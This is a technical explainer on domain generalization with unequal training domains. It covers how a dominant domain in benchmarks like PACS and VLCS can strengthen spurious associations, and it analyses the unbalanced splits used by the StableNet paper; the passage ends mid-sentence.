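# Domain generalization with unequal training domains and spurious associations

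## What is domain generalization, and what are unequal domains?

Domain generalization is the study of how to train a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a source it has never seen. Suppose a developer wants a program that names the object in a picture, and trains it on 5,000 sketches, 1,000 photographs and 1,000 cartoons. Users then give it paintings. The program can only use what it learned from the other three styles, and five of every seven training pictures were sketches. If most of the sketched horses happen to face left, the program may rely on that direction to identify horses, and there may be too few photographs and cartoons to correct the error.

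A *domain* is a group of examples that share a source or a style, such as X-rays from one hospital or sketches. The *source domains* supply the training data, and the *target domain* appears only at test time. A *domain label* records which domain an example came from, and only some methods need these labels. In the case above, sketches are the *dominant domain*, photographs and cartoons are *minor domains*, and the *domain ratio* is 5:1:1.

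*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) formalizes the problem. Each source domain $d$ has $n_d$ examples drawn independently from a probability distribution $P(X^d, Y^d)$ over inputs and classes, and the goal is a predictor that performs well on a new domain with its own distribution. The developer has no data from the new domain, whereas in unsupervised domain adaptation unlabelled examples from it are available during training. The developer therefore has to assume that some relation between input and class holds in every domain, and methods differ mainly in which relation that is.

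The simplest way to train is to put all the source examples in one pile and ignore where they came from. This is *pooled training*, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization or ERM. It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction $f(x_i)$ is far from the correct class $y_i$. Grouping the same sum by domain gives

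$$\sum_{d}\frac{n_d}{n}\,R_d$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss within domain $d$. Each domain therefore counts in proportion to its size. At 5:1:1, sketches carry 71% of the total, and photographs and cartoons 14% each. A change that lowers the average loss on sketches by 0.1 is worth making under this formula even if it raises the loss on photographs and on cartoons by 0.2.

Not every method uses this average. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) defines its objective as an average of the domain averages, which gives each domain the same weight whatever its size. Drawing the same number of images from each domain at every training step has much the same effect. *Self-Balanced Learning for Domain Generalization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) draws 128 images from each source domain before applying any further weights. Whether a large domain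 dominates the loss can therefore depend on how images are sampled, a detail found in the implementation notes.

A dominant domain may lead a model to learn a *spurious association*, which is a link between a feature and the class that holds in the training data but not in the target domain. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the StableNet method, gives the standard illustration. If most training pictures of dogs show them in water, a model links water with the label "dog". It is then prone to misclassify a dog on dry land or a cat in water. When Zhang and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced an ordinary image network trained on such pictures, they found that both the dogs and the water did.

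Training on several source domains is supposed to keep a model from relying on spurious associations. If dogs stand in water in the photographs but on blank paper in the sketches, the model cannot use water to identify dogs in both. But this helps only if the sketches influence training, and they have little influence when most of the images are photographs.

### PACS and VLCS

PACS is one of two image collections that recur in this research. Li and colleagues assembled it from existing photo and sketch datasets and from Google Images. It is named for its four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

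VLCS combines four older photo datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN09, and keeps the five classes they share: bird, car, chair, dog and person. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) lists its size as 10,729 images. Nearly all of them are real photographs, so the domains differ in what the collectors photographed and how they framed it. According to *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023), Caltech pictures centre on one object, while the other three datasets show whole scenes. These differences are milder than differences of style. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on a domain the model had not trained on than on one it had, by an average of 20.2 points for PACS and 10.0 for VLCS.

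The table gives the size of each domain. The VLCS figures cover only the 70% of images that Zhang and colleagues set aside for training.

| Collection | Domain | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketch | 3,929 | 39% |
| PACS | Cartoon | 2,344 | 23% |
| PACS | Art painting | 2,048 | 20% |
| PACS | Photo | 1,670 | 17% |
| VLCS (training part) | PASCAL VOC | 2,363 | 31% |
| VLCS (training part) | SUN | 2,297 | 31% |
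| VLCS (training part) | LabelMe | 1,859 | 25% |
| VLCS (training part) | Caltech | 991 | 13% |

The domains in both collections are unequal even before anyone alters them, with the largest about 2.4 times the size of the smallest. Li and colleagues argued for PACS partly on the grounds that sketches are scarce and photographs plentiful, yet sketches are its largest domain and photographs its smallest. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* calls PACS "simple and balanced", which is fair only by comparison with domain sizes in a ratio like 5:1:1.

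### Holding out one domain at a time

Researchers usually test domain generalization by holding out one domain, training a model on the others, and measuring its accuracy on the held-out domain. They repeat this until each domain has been held out once. PACS has four domains, so this requires four separate models. Li and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the images from the source domains, kept one tenth for tuning, and tested on all the images in the held-out domain.

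Accuracy varies a good deal with the target domain. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used pooled training with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and reached 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. On VLCS they reached 97.6% on Caltech but 63.3% on LabelMe. Papers usually report the unweighted average over the four targets, here 85.7% for PACS, so the 1,670 photographs count as much as the 3,929 sketches.

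The choice of target also changes how unequal the sources are. When sketches are the target, the remaining PACS domains are fairly close in size, and the largest (cartoons) supplies 39% of the training images. In the other three standard PACS tests, sketches are a source domain and supply between 47% and 51% of the training images.

Kim and colleagues calculated a similar measure for VLCS, the normalized variance in source domain size. It is 0.016 when Caltech is the target and between 0.150 and 0.169 for the other three targets. Most methods do far better on Caltech, which Kim and colleagues attribute to source domains that are closer in size. This explanation is doubtful because Caltech's pictures centre on one object, which probably makes them easier to classify whatever the model trained on. Four targets are too few to separate the two explanations.

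Unequal sources affect model selection as well as training. A developer must choose the learning rate and other settings without looking at the target. One common method, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe, is to hold out part of each source domain, pool these parts and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. If the ratio is 5:1:1, five sevenths of the pool are also sketches.

### Unequal domains, unequal classes and uneven pairings

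"Imbalance" can mean several things in this literature, and readers can easily mistake a result about one kind for a result about another. Each example below uses invented counts for 2,100 images across two classes and three domains.

In this collection only the domains differ in size:

| | Horse | House |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 750 | 750 |
| Photo | 150 | 150 |
| Cartoon | 150 | 150 |

Here only the classes differ in size:

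| | Horse | House |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 600 | 100 |
| Photo | 600 | 100 |
| Cartoon | 600 | 100 |

And here every domain has 700 images and every class has 1,050, but the classes fall unevenly across the domains:

| | Horse | House |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 650 | 50 |
| Photo | 200 | 500 |
| Cartoon | 200 | 500 |

Consider a lazy rule that only checks whether a picture is a sketch, answering "horse" if it is and "house" if it is not. With unevenly paired classes the rule is right for 1,650 of the 2,100 images, or 79%. With unequal domains it is right for 1,050, or 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The reason is that half the pictures in every domain are horses, so the probability of a class given the domain equals its overall probability:

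$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{domain})=P(\text{class})$$

This holds at any domain ratio, whether 5:1:1 or 500:1:1, as long as the *class proportions* (the share of each class among a domain's examples) are the same in every domain. When only the classes are unequal, the domain still gives no information about the class, but a model may learn to answer "horse" every time, which is right for 86% of the images.

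Unequal domain sizes alone therefore do not make "this is a sketch" a useful clue to the class. The risk comes from features that vary between pictures within the dominant domain, such as the direction the horses face. If such a feature is associated with a class among the sketches, pooled training gives that association the combined weight of all the sketches.

Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, tested the effect of uneven pairing between domains and classes. They used pooled training on two collections of digit images and varied the number of examples of each digit in each collection, with the same balanced test sets throughout. When all digits were equally common in both collections, accuracy was 90.5%. When the same digits were rarer in both, the model still represented a given digit similarly across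 the collections. When the rare digits differed between the collections, the model's features split by collection and accuracy was lowest, because the model could use the collection as a shortcut to guess the digit. These tests used domains the model had trained on, so they don't show how much the shortcut would hurt accuracy in an unseen domain. Yang and colleagues concluded that examples should be counted by domain-class pair (sketched houses, for example), not by domain or class alone.

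Real datasets combine all of these imbalances. The PACS training split listed in *RADAR* (2026) has 1,555 dogs and 846 houses. VLCS is far more skewed by class. *Domain-Agnostic Feature Modulation for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that the most common class outnumbers the rarest by 4.6 to 1 in the PASCAL VOC domain and by about 62 to 1 in SUN. The mix of classes also differs between domains, as *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024) notes for PACS. In the counts published by Zhang and colleagues, houses make up 17% of the PACS photographs (280 of 1,670) but 2% of the sketches (80 of 3,929), and people make up 26% of the photographs but 4% of the sketches. Horses are more common in the sketches (21%) than in the photographs (12%).

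A poor score on ordinary PACS therefore can't be attributed to domain size alone. Neither can a poor score on a resampled version, unless its domains also have matching class proportions. Zhang and colleagues say in their main text that class proportions stay the same across domains in their unbalanced setting, but they acknowledge in their appendix that the proportions may differ.

### Why researchers assumed equal domains

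Kim and colleagues observed in 2021 that most methods assumed the source data was well balanced across both domains and classes. Part of the reason is probably that methods were developed around benchmarks that measure the effect of style, and people building such benchmarks pick a few clearly different styles and gather roughly the same number of pictures in each. An objective that weights each domain equally, like that of Li and colleagues, also hides differences in domain size.

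Zhang and colleagues challenged the assumption. They argued that most datasets mix hidden, unlabelled domains in unequal proportions. For example, a set of dog photographs from the web may contain thousands taken on grass and a handful taken on snow, with no record of which is which. Several methods already tried to work without domain labels by inferring the hidden domains from the images, but according to Zhang and colleagues, these methods implicitly relied on the domains being similar in size. Their own method, StableNet, needs neither domain labels nor equal domains. It weights the training images so that the model's features become statistically independent of one another. To test it, they made one source domain dominant, at ratios of up to 5:1:1.

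Later work has mostly moved on to a combined problem. In *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, Cao, Liu and Chen (2026) write that existing methods still typically assume the same class proportions in every domain. They use "imbalanced domain generalization" for cases where both the images and the class proportions differ between domains. In their example, one hospital has mostly pneumonia cases and another has mostly enlarged hearts, so a method that makes the two hospitals' data look alike may match one disease to the other. This could happen even if both hospitals sent the same number of scans. Cao, Liu and Chen also warn that domains with many samples tend to dominate training.

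## How does a dominant domain teach a false association?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Because the pooled loss weights each domain by its share of the images, its gradient does too:

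$$\nabla L=\sum_d \pi_d\,\nabla R_d,\qquad \pi_d=\frac{n_d}{n}$$

If the separate domains have gradients of about the same size, sketches at 5:1:1 supply 71% of each step.

The dominant domain's influence is greatest early in training, because an image's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct about it. If the average sketch comes to produce a tenth of the gradient of the average photograph or cartoon, sketches contribute 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 units against 2 from the other domains, and their share of the total falls from 71% to 20%.

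The harm this does depends on the target. Cao and colleagues prove an upper bound on a model's error in an unseen domain. One part of the bound is also a weighted sum of source losses, but its weights come from the mixture of sources that most resembles the target. If the target looks mostly like photographs, the loss on photographs gets the most weight in the bound, whereas pooled training at 5:1:1 gives it a seventh of the weight.

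### A background and an object

Take two equally common classes, cows and camels. The background agrees with the class when a cow stands on grass or a camel on sand. In this invented example it agrees in 90% of the images in domain A, 50% in domain B and 10% in domain C. Across the pool, it agrees in a proportion

$$q=\sum_d \pi_d\,q_d$$

where $q_d$ is the agreement within domain $d$. With equal sizes, $q$ is 50% and the background says nothing about the class. If A is $r$ times as large as each of the others, $q=(0.9r+0.6)/(r+2)$, which is 60% at 2:1:1 and about 73% at 5:1:1. No image has changed its background. Only the mix of domains is different.

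Now add a second cue, the animal's shape, which indicates the right class 80% of the time in every domain. Among animals of the same class, shape and background are independent. When the shape suggests a cow and the background suggests a camel, the odds that the animal is a cow are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

At 5:1:1 the odds are about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The table gives this probability at other ratios.

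| Domain ratio (A:B:C) | Background agrees with class, whole pool | Probability that the shape is right when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2:1:1 | 60% | 73% |
| 3:1:1 | 66% | 67% |
| 5:1:1 | 73% | 60% |
| 10:1:1 | 80% | 50% |
| 20:1:1 | 85% | 42% |

Below a ratio of 10:1:1, the best classifier for the pooled data follows the shape when the two cues conflict. At 10:1:1 the cues do equally well, and above that ratio the best classifier follows the background. At this switch, accuracy in a target domain that resembles C falls abruptly from 80% to 10%. Accuracy on the pooled training data stays at 80% or slightly above, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

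The ratio at which a classifier switches from shape to background depends heavily on how accurate the shape cue is. If shape is right 70% of the time, the classifier switches at 4:1:1. If shape is right more than 90% of the time, it never switches, because no domain A, however large, can raise $q$ above 90%. At 5:1:1, the most unequal ratio that Zhang and colleagues used, background is the better cue only if shape is right less than 73% of the time. Objects in PACS are probably easier to recognize than that, since the lowest accuracy Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for an unseen PACS domain was 78%. So this arithmetic alone gives little reason to expect a 5:1:1 ratio to seriously harm a classifier.

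The example also assumes that the classifier cannot tell which domain an image comes from. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a classifier that can. It estimates the probability of each domain from the image and combines the best predictions for each:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_e p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the class, $x$ is the image and $e$ is the domain. In the example, such a classifier would use the background in A, the shape in B, and the opposite of what the background suggests in C. If the domains are easy to tell apart, these rules are the same at every ratio. They also score better on the training domains than using the shape alone, but they can fail badly in a new domain, where the classifier would apply the rules of whichever training domain the image resembled. This matters for PACS, where sketches look very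 different from photographs. The arithmetic of pooled agreement applies better to hidden domains, such as dogs on grass and dogs on snow in a single collection of photographs.

### When every domain shares the association

Equal sizes removed the association only because A and C happened to cancel out. If the background agrees with the class in 90% of the images in all three domains, then

$$q=0.9\times(\pi_A+\pi_B+\pi_C)=0.9$$

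at any domain ratio. The best pooled classifier now prefers the background to the 80% shape cue whether the ratio is 1:1:1 or 10:1:1, and making the domains equal does not help.

Wu (2023), in *Explore the Influential Samples in Domain Generalization*, calls such a feature a "spurious invariance". For example, suppose most dogs are black in both photographs and paintings. Pooling the two can weaken an association that is common only in photographs, such as dogs with green backgrounds, but colour still helps identify dogs in both. It fails only in the target domain, sketches, which have no colour. The photographs include some white dogs, but too few to have much effect on training. Wu proposes finding such exceptions and moving them into a new domain. Weighting whole domains cannot separate out these exceptions, because the black and white dogs in each domain receive the same weight.

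### Why networks use the background when the object is enough

If shape always predicted the label correctly, the best classifier for the pooled data would ignore the background, whatever the ratio between the domains. Networks often use the background anyway. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens, using tasks that should be easy.

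Nagarajan and colleagues began with a dataset of four points, a cow and a camel each on grass and on sand. Each point has one number for the animal's shape and one for the background. They considered the max-margin classifier, the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Gradient descent approaches this boundary in simple linear models if training goes on long enough. On these four points, the max-margin classifier does not use the background, however strong the association between animal and background. The failure of real classifiers must therefore come from something missing from this dataset or from stopping training early, and they found evidence of both.

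What the four points leave out is variety. A linear classifier needs larger coefficients to separate many varied images than to separate a few, possibly because a bigger sample includes more awkward cases. The max-margin classifier is the one that separates the classes with the smallest coefficients. It can keep them small by using the background for most images and the shape only for the few where the background misleads. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $\rho$ be the size of the coefficients needed to separate those few images by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If a background that suggests "cow" counts as +1 and one that suggests "camel" as −1, the coefficient on the background, $w_{\text{sp}}$, lies within these limits:

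$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

If $\rho$ is 0.04, the coefficient is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any cow that was on the correct side of the boundary by the required margin of 1. If $\rho$ is 0.25 or more, the lower bound on the coefficient is zero or negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the classifier uses the background.

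Stopping early matters because of an effect called statistical skew. When training begins, every image has about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average association between each feature and the class. For the background, this is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. In the cow and camel example at 5:1:1, it is 0.46, with domain A contributing +0.57, B nothing and C −0.11. The background's coefficient therefore grows at almost half the rate of the coefficient on a perfect shape cue. If the domains are equal in size, it doesn't grow at all. Later steps shrink the background's relative influence, but only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving that influence takes the square of the training time, for example a million steps instead of 1,000.

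Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews by making two copies of a set of images, one with an added feature that matched the class and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates give an association more weight without adding variety, so only the statistical skew can have an effect. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the added feature than networks trained on equal numbers of each kind, both on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). This is good evidence that extra weight alone, which a dominant domain also provides, can strengthen a shortcut.

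In another experiment, which resembles training on unequal domains, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and animal. When every test picture was green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by 20% or more. They traced this to a hidden association between the animal and part of the difference between two colour channels. So a model can do badly on a minority style even when the style gives no clue to the class.

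Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Such a model can memorize any image that its general rule gets wrong, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that it tends towards the rule that leaves the fewest images to memorize. With 7,000 images of cows and camels split 5:1:1 across the domains, the background is wrong for 1,900 images and the 80% shape cue for 1,400, so using shape requires less memorization. Background requires less once the ratio passes 10:1:1, the same point as before.

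They tested the idea on 3,000 artificial examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the class 90% of the time. The error rate in the group each model handled worst was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. With agreement at 50%, large models beat all the small ones. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blonde hair is associated with women, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for large ones, even though training gave extra weight to the smaller groups.

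In these experiments, the majority is the images where the spurious feature agrees with the class, and the minority is the images where it disagrees. These groups are not domains, and a dominant domain contains both. In the cow and camel example, a 5:1:1 domain ratio produces a majority of only 73%. The simulations use 90%, and the main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues requires more than 99.9%. A domain ratio can lead to the same failure, but only if the association within the dominant domain is very strong or the object is hard to recognize.

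### Which cue the network learns first

Several analyses from 2026 follow the two cues through training. In the account by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a network learns the background faster than the object at the start if

$$\beta^{s}(2q-1)>\beta^{c}$$

where $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature. This contains the same factor, $2q-1$, that governs the first steps of gradient descent. At 2:1:1 in the example, the background would have to be five times as strong as the shape. At 5:1:1 it would need to be only 2.2 times as strong, and at equal sizes no strength would be enough. Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" without a strict definition, so nobody can use the formula to work out a safe ratio for PACS. Their proof also covers only the early part of training in an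 idealized, very wide network. They did see the same order in practice. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, a ResNet-50's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

The analysis closest to unequal domains is Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They treat the training data as clusters of different sizes and show that a linear network learns the features of larger clusters faster. They also calculate how much influence each cluster keeps at the end of training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$, the coefficient for a cluster with share $\pi_k$ has size

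$$\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

A large cluster keeps its advantage only when the images within clusters vary substantially, as real images do. When the variance within clusters is 1, a cluster with five sevenths of the data gets a coefficient of 0.42 and one with a seventh gets 0.125. When the variance is 0.01, the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.93. The advantage can also persist under a penalty on large margins, so the geometric skew cannot be the whole explanation. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in a ResNet-18, but their clusters form around shortcuts such as background or colour. No one has tested whether sketches and photographs behave the same way.

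It is less clear whether a network that starts with the shortcut ever learns the real rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task where the class depends on whether two inputs match, while a third input agrees with the class in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network uses it to classify this majority by a wide margin, learning slows and the real rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. However, the proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, whereas a fixed domain ratio normally keeps that share fixed. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary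 evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

More data can help too, and the amount needed depends on the domain ratio. Marty and colleagues model learning as compression. The learner picks the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to record the classes given its predictions. A background rule is usually simpler to describe than a shape rule but makes worse predictions. In the cows and camels example, recording the classes takes 0.72 bits per image with the shape rule. With the background rule, it takes 1 bit at equal sizes, 0.97 at 2:1:1 and 0.84 at 5:1:1. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes the smaller one after about 3,600 images at equal sizes, 4,000 at 2:1:1 and 8,200 at 5:1:1. From 10:1:1 onwards, its total never becomes the smaller one. On this account, a dominant domain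 can do damage well before the tipping point by raising the amount of data a network needs to drop the shortcut. The 1,000 bits are invented, but the pattern holds for any positive figure.

In one experiment, however, networks were more likely to overcome a shortcut when it agreed with the class more often in training. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. A run succeeded if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. None of 30 two-layer networks succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the class in half the training examples, but 23 of 30 did when it agreed in 90%.

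Chou and Hoang suggest that the network quickly fits the examples that follow the shortcut, whose gradients then almost vanish. At 90% agreement, the exceptions produced a gradient 9 to 17 times as large as the rest. But the factor of 9 comes from one-layer networks, none of which succeeded, so larger gradients are not enough by themselves. The one-layer networks did best with balanced data, where 10 of 30 succeeded. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also undid much of the gain. Of the 21 two-layer networks that succeeded at some point, 15 later went back to the shortcut.

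The task was arithmetic, with an exact rule and no noise. Photographs are messier, and a network may never fit the dominant domain closely enough for its gradients to vanish. Still, the result shows that a more unequal mix doesn't always produce a worse model, and that network size can reverse the effect.

### A small test on PACS

Unlike these analyses, a small experiment by Cao and colleagues used domains like those in PACS. For each of seven classes, they drew 100 images from one domain, 20 from another and 4 from a third, giving 868 images at a ratio of 25:5:1. For comparison, they trained on 10 images per class from each domain, or 210 in all. Every class was equally common within each domain.

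In the balanced version, the loss on validation images was similar in all three domains. In the unequal version, the smallest domain had the highest and least stable loss. Cao and colleagues also found that the smallest domain was closer to the largest in the trained network's features than it was in the balanced version, which they interpret as the large domain absorbing the small one. The source domains were also farther from the target. A method that makes features from different domains more alike reduced the distances, but the smallest domain still had a higher loss than the largest.

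The higher loss on the smallest domain is weak evidence about dominance. That domain had 28 training images in the unequal version and 70 in the balanced one, and a model would probably do worse on it with only 28 even if the other domains were just as small. The distances are better evidence. They come from two separately trained networks whose features may differ in scale, but a difference in scale would raise or lower all the distances together, and here one fell while the other rose. A general shortage of images cannot explain why the distance to the target grew, because the unequal version had four times as much data. A fairer comparison would keep the total at 210 images, for example with 24, 5 and 1 images per class in the three domains.

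Cao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a dominant domain changes how a network represents the others. It does not establish that the network learned a false association from that domain, because they measured distance to the target rather than accuracy on it and did not track any particular feature, such as a background or the direction an animal faces.

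## How are unequal versions of PACS and VLCS built?

Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests that do measure accuracy on an unseen target domain. They discarded images from PACS and VLCS until one source domain was much larger than the others. The choice of which images to discard affects more than the domain ratio, and some of these side effects are large enough to matter when comparing scores.

### One dominant domain for every class

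In the *unbalanced setting*, all classes share the same three source domains and the same target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one domain as the target and keep it out of training.
2. Pick one of the other three at random as the dominant domain, and keep all its images.
3. Draw a random subset of each minor domain, so that the domain ratio is 5:1:1, 3:1:1 or 2:1:1.
4. Train a model on what is left and test it on images from the target.

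Zhang and colleagues repeated this with each domain as the target. When sketches were the target, for example, they kept all 2,048 art paintings but cut the cartoons from 2,344 to 405 and the photographs from 1,670 to 405. The table gives all eight splits at 5:1:1.

| Collection | Target | Dominant domain | Minor domains | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketch | Art painting 2,048 | Cartoon 405, photo 405 | 784 |
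| PACS | Photo | Sketch 3,929 | Art painting 779, cartoon 779 | 331 |
| PACS | Cartoon | Photo 1,670 | Art painting 327, sketch 327 | 466 |
| PACS | Art painting | Cartoon 2,344 | Photo 463, sketch 463 | 407 |
| VLCS | SUN | Caltech 991 | LabelMe 196, PASCAL 196 | 458 |
| VLCS | PASCAL | SUN 2,297 | Caltech 350, LabelMe 372 | 470 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | PASCAL 2,363 | Caltech 448, SUN 401 | 370 |
| VLCS | Caltech | LabelMe 1,859 | PASCAL 367, SUN 367 | 196 |

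The last row lists 1,859 images for LabelMe, which corrects the published figure of 1,589 for the 5:1:1 split. The 3:1:1 and 2:1:1 splits also have 1,859. The minor domains in the 5:1:1 split have 367 images each, which is close to a fifth of 1,859 (372) but well above a fifth of 1,589 (318), so the published figure probably has two digits swapped.

The test sets are small. In PACS they contain about a fifth of the target domain, whereas Li and colleagues tested on all of it. The paper's code repository, *StableNet*, includes a file for each 5:1:1 split, and its accuracies agree with the test sizes in the table. The accuracy on photographs, 94.864%, is 314 correct out of 331, and the other seven figures for this setting also correspond to whole numbers of images. If a model's accuracy is $a$ on $m$ test images, its standard error from the choice of images alone is

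$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

An accuracy of 80% on the 196 Caltech images has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two methods is usually smaller because both classify the same images, but a one-point gap on Caltech is a difference of only about two images.

Zhang and colleagues paired each target with only one dominant domain, so they tested four of the 12 combinations of target and dominant domain that are possible in PACS. They used the same four at every ratio. Sketches are dominant only when photographs are the target, so if a model does badly on photographs, nobody can tell from this design whether the cause is the imbalance itself or the choice of sketches as the dominant domain.

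Steeper ratios also leave less training data, because the dominant domain keeps all its images while the minor domains lose some. With sketches as the target, the full source domains have 6,062 images and the 5:1:1 version has 2,858, so a drop in accuracy between the two could come from the smaller total. A fairer comparison would train on about 953 images from each source domain, which matches the 5:1:1 total without a dominant domain. Zhang and colleagues did not include one and instead used what they call the classic setting, the usual test on source domains of roughly similar size.

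### Where the ratios miss, and why

Some VLCS splits differ substantially from their nominal ratio. When SUN is dominant, a 5:1:1 ratio requires 459 images from each minor domain. Caltech supplies 350 and LabelMe 372, so the true ratio is about 6.6:1:1.1. At a nominal 2:1:1, the true ratio is 3.7:1:1.3. Neither minor domain was short of images overall, since Caltech had 991 and LabelMe 1,859.

The published counts fit a rule that Zhang and colleagues do not state. For each class, they seem to have taken a fifth as many images from each minor domain as the dominant domain has, or all of the minor domain's images if it had fewer. The split with PASCAL dominant fits this rule exactly. The class sizes below come from their other split tables, which number the five classes, presumably in alphabetical order.

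| Class | PASCAL (dominant) | One fifth, rounded down | Taken from Caltech | Taken from SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 231 | 46 | 46 | 14 (all) |
| Car | 489 | 97 | 86 (all) | 97 |
| Chair | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dog | 294 | 58 | 47 (all) | 21 (all) |
| Person | 1,049 | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| Total | 2,363 | 470 | 448 | 401 |

The totals of 448 and 401 match the published split. For the other 5:1:1 splits, every count the rule gives is within five images of the published one.

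This explains why the main text and appendix of the StableNet paper contradict each other on class proportions. In PACS at 5:1:1, every minor domain has enough images of every class, so its class proportions match those of the dominant domain apart from rounding. In VLCS, the minor domains often don't have enough images of some classes. When PASCAL is dominant, birds make up 10% of the PASCAL images but 3% of the SUN images, so an image's domain gives some information about its class.

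Milder ratios make the mismatch worse because they require more images from the minor domains. At 2:1:1 with sketches dominant, matching the 816 sketched horses would require 408 horses from each minor domain, but PACS has only 201 painted horses and 324 cartoon horses. The final counts are 3,929 sketches, 1,424 paintings and 1,681 cartoons, a ratio of 2.8:1:1.2. The 5:1:1 version of PACS is therefore the cleanest test of domain size, and differences in scores between the 5:1:1, 3:1:1 and 2:1:1 versions can't be attributed to the ratio alone.

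In the cleanest version, each minor domain copies the class proportions of the dominant one, so any class that is rare in the dominant domain is rare in the whole training set. Houses and people, for example, are rare among the sketches but far more common among the photographs. When sketches are dominant and photographs are the target, the 5:1:1 version has about 112 houses (2%) and 224 people (4%) among its 5,487 training images. If all the source images were used, people would make up 12%. A model could therefore score badly on photographs because it was trained on few houses and people, even if it learned nothing false from the sketches.

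Classes can be severely imbalanced. In the same split, horses outnumber houses by about 10 to 1, and in the VLCS split with SUN dominant, people outnumber birds by roughly 70 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as completely different from class imbalance, and they found that methods designed for class imbalance did no better than ordinary training. This result is a reason to doubt that class imbalance is the main difficulty, but it is still part of the test.

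### A different dominant domain for each class

The *unbalanced and flexible setting* gives each class its own dominant, minor and target domains. Zhang and colleagues had in mind classes with different surroundings, such as birds, which sit in trees and are rarely in water, and fish, for which the reverse is true. They chose the domains at random for each class, trained one model on all the classes together, and tested it on each class in its target domain, which they had held out for that class. The table shows the PACS version at 5:1:1. In each row, the largest training count belongs to the class's dominant domain, and "test" marks its target domain.

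| Class | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70 | 70 | 350 | test: 772 |
| Elephant | test: 202 | 82 | 411 | 82 |
| Giraffe | 163 | 32 | 32 | test: 753 |
| Guitar | 167 | test: 184 | 33 | 33 |
| Horse | 58 | test: 201 | 291 | 58 |
| House | test: 280 | 51 | 259 | 51 |
| Person | 80 | 404 | 80 | test: 160 |
| All training images | 538 | 639 | 1,456 | 224 |

In this version, style predicts class. There are 233 guitars among the 2,857 training images, but 167 of them are among the 538 photographs:

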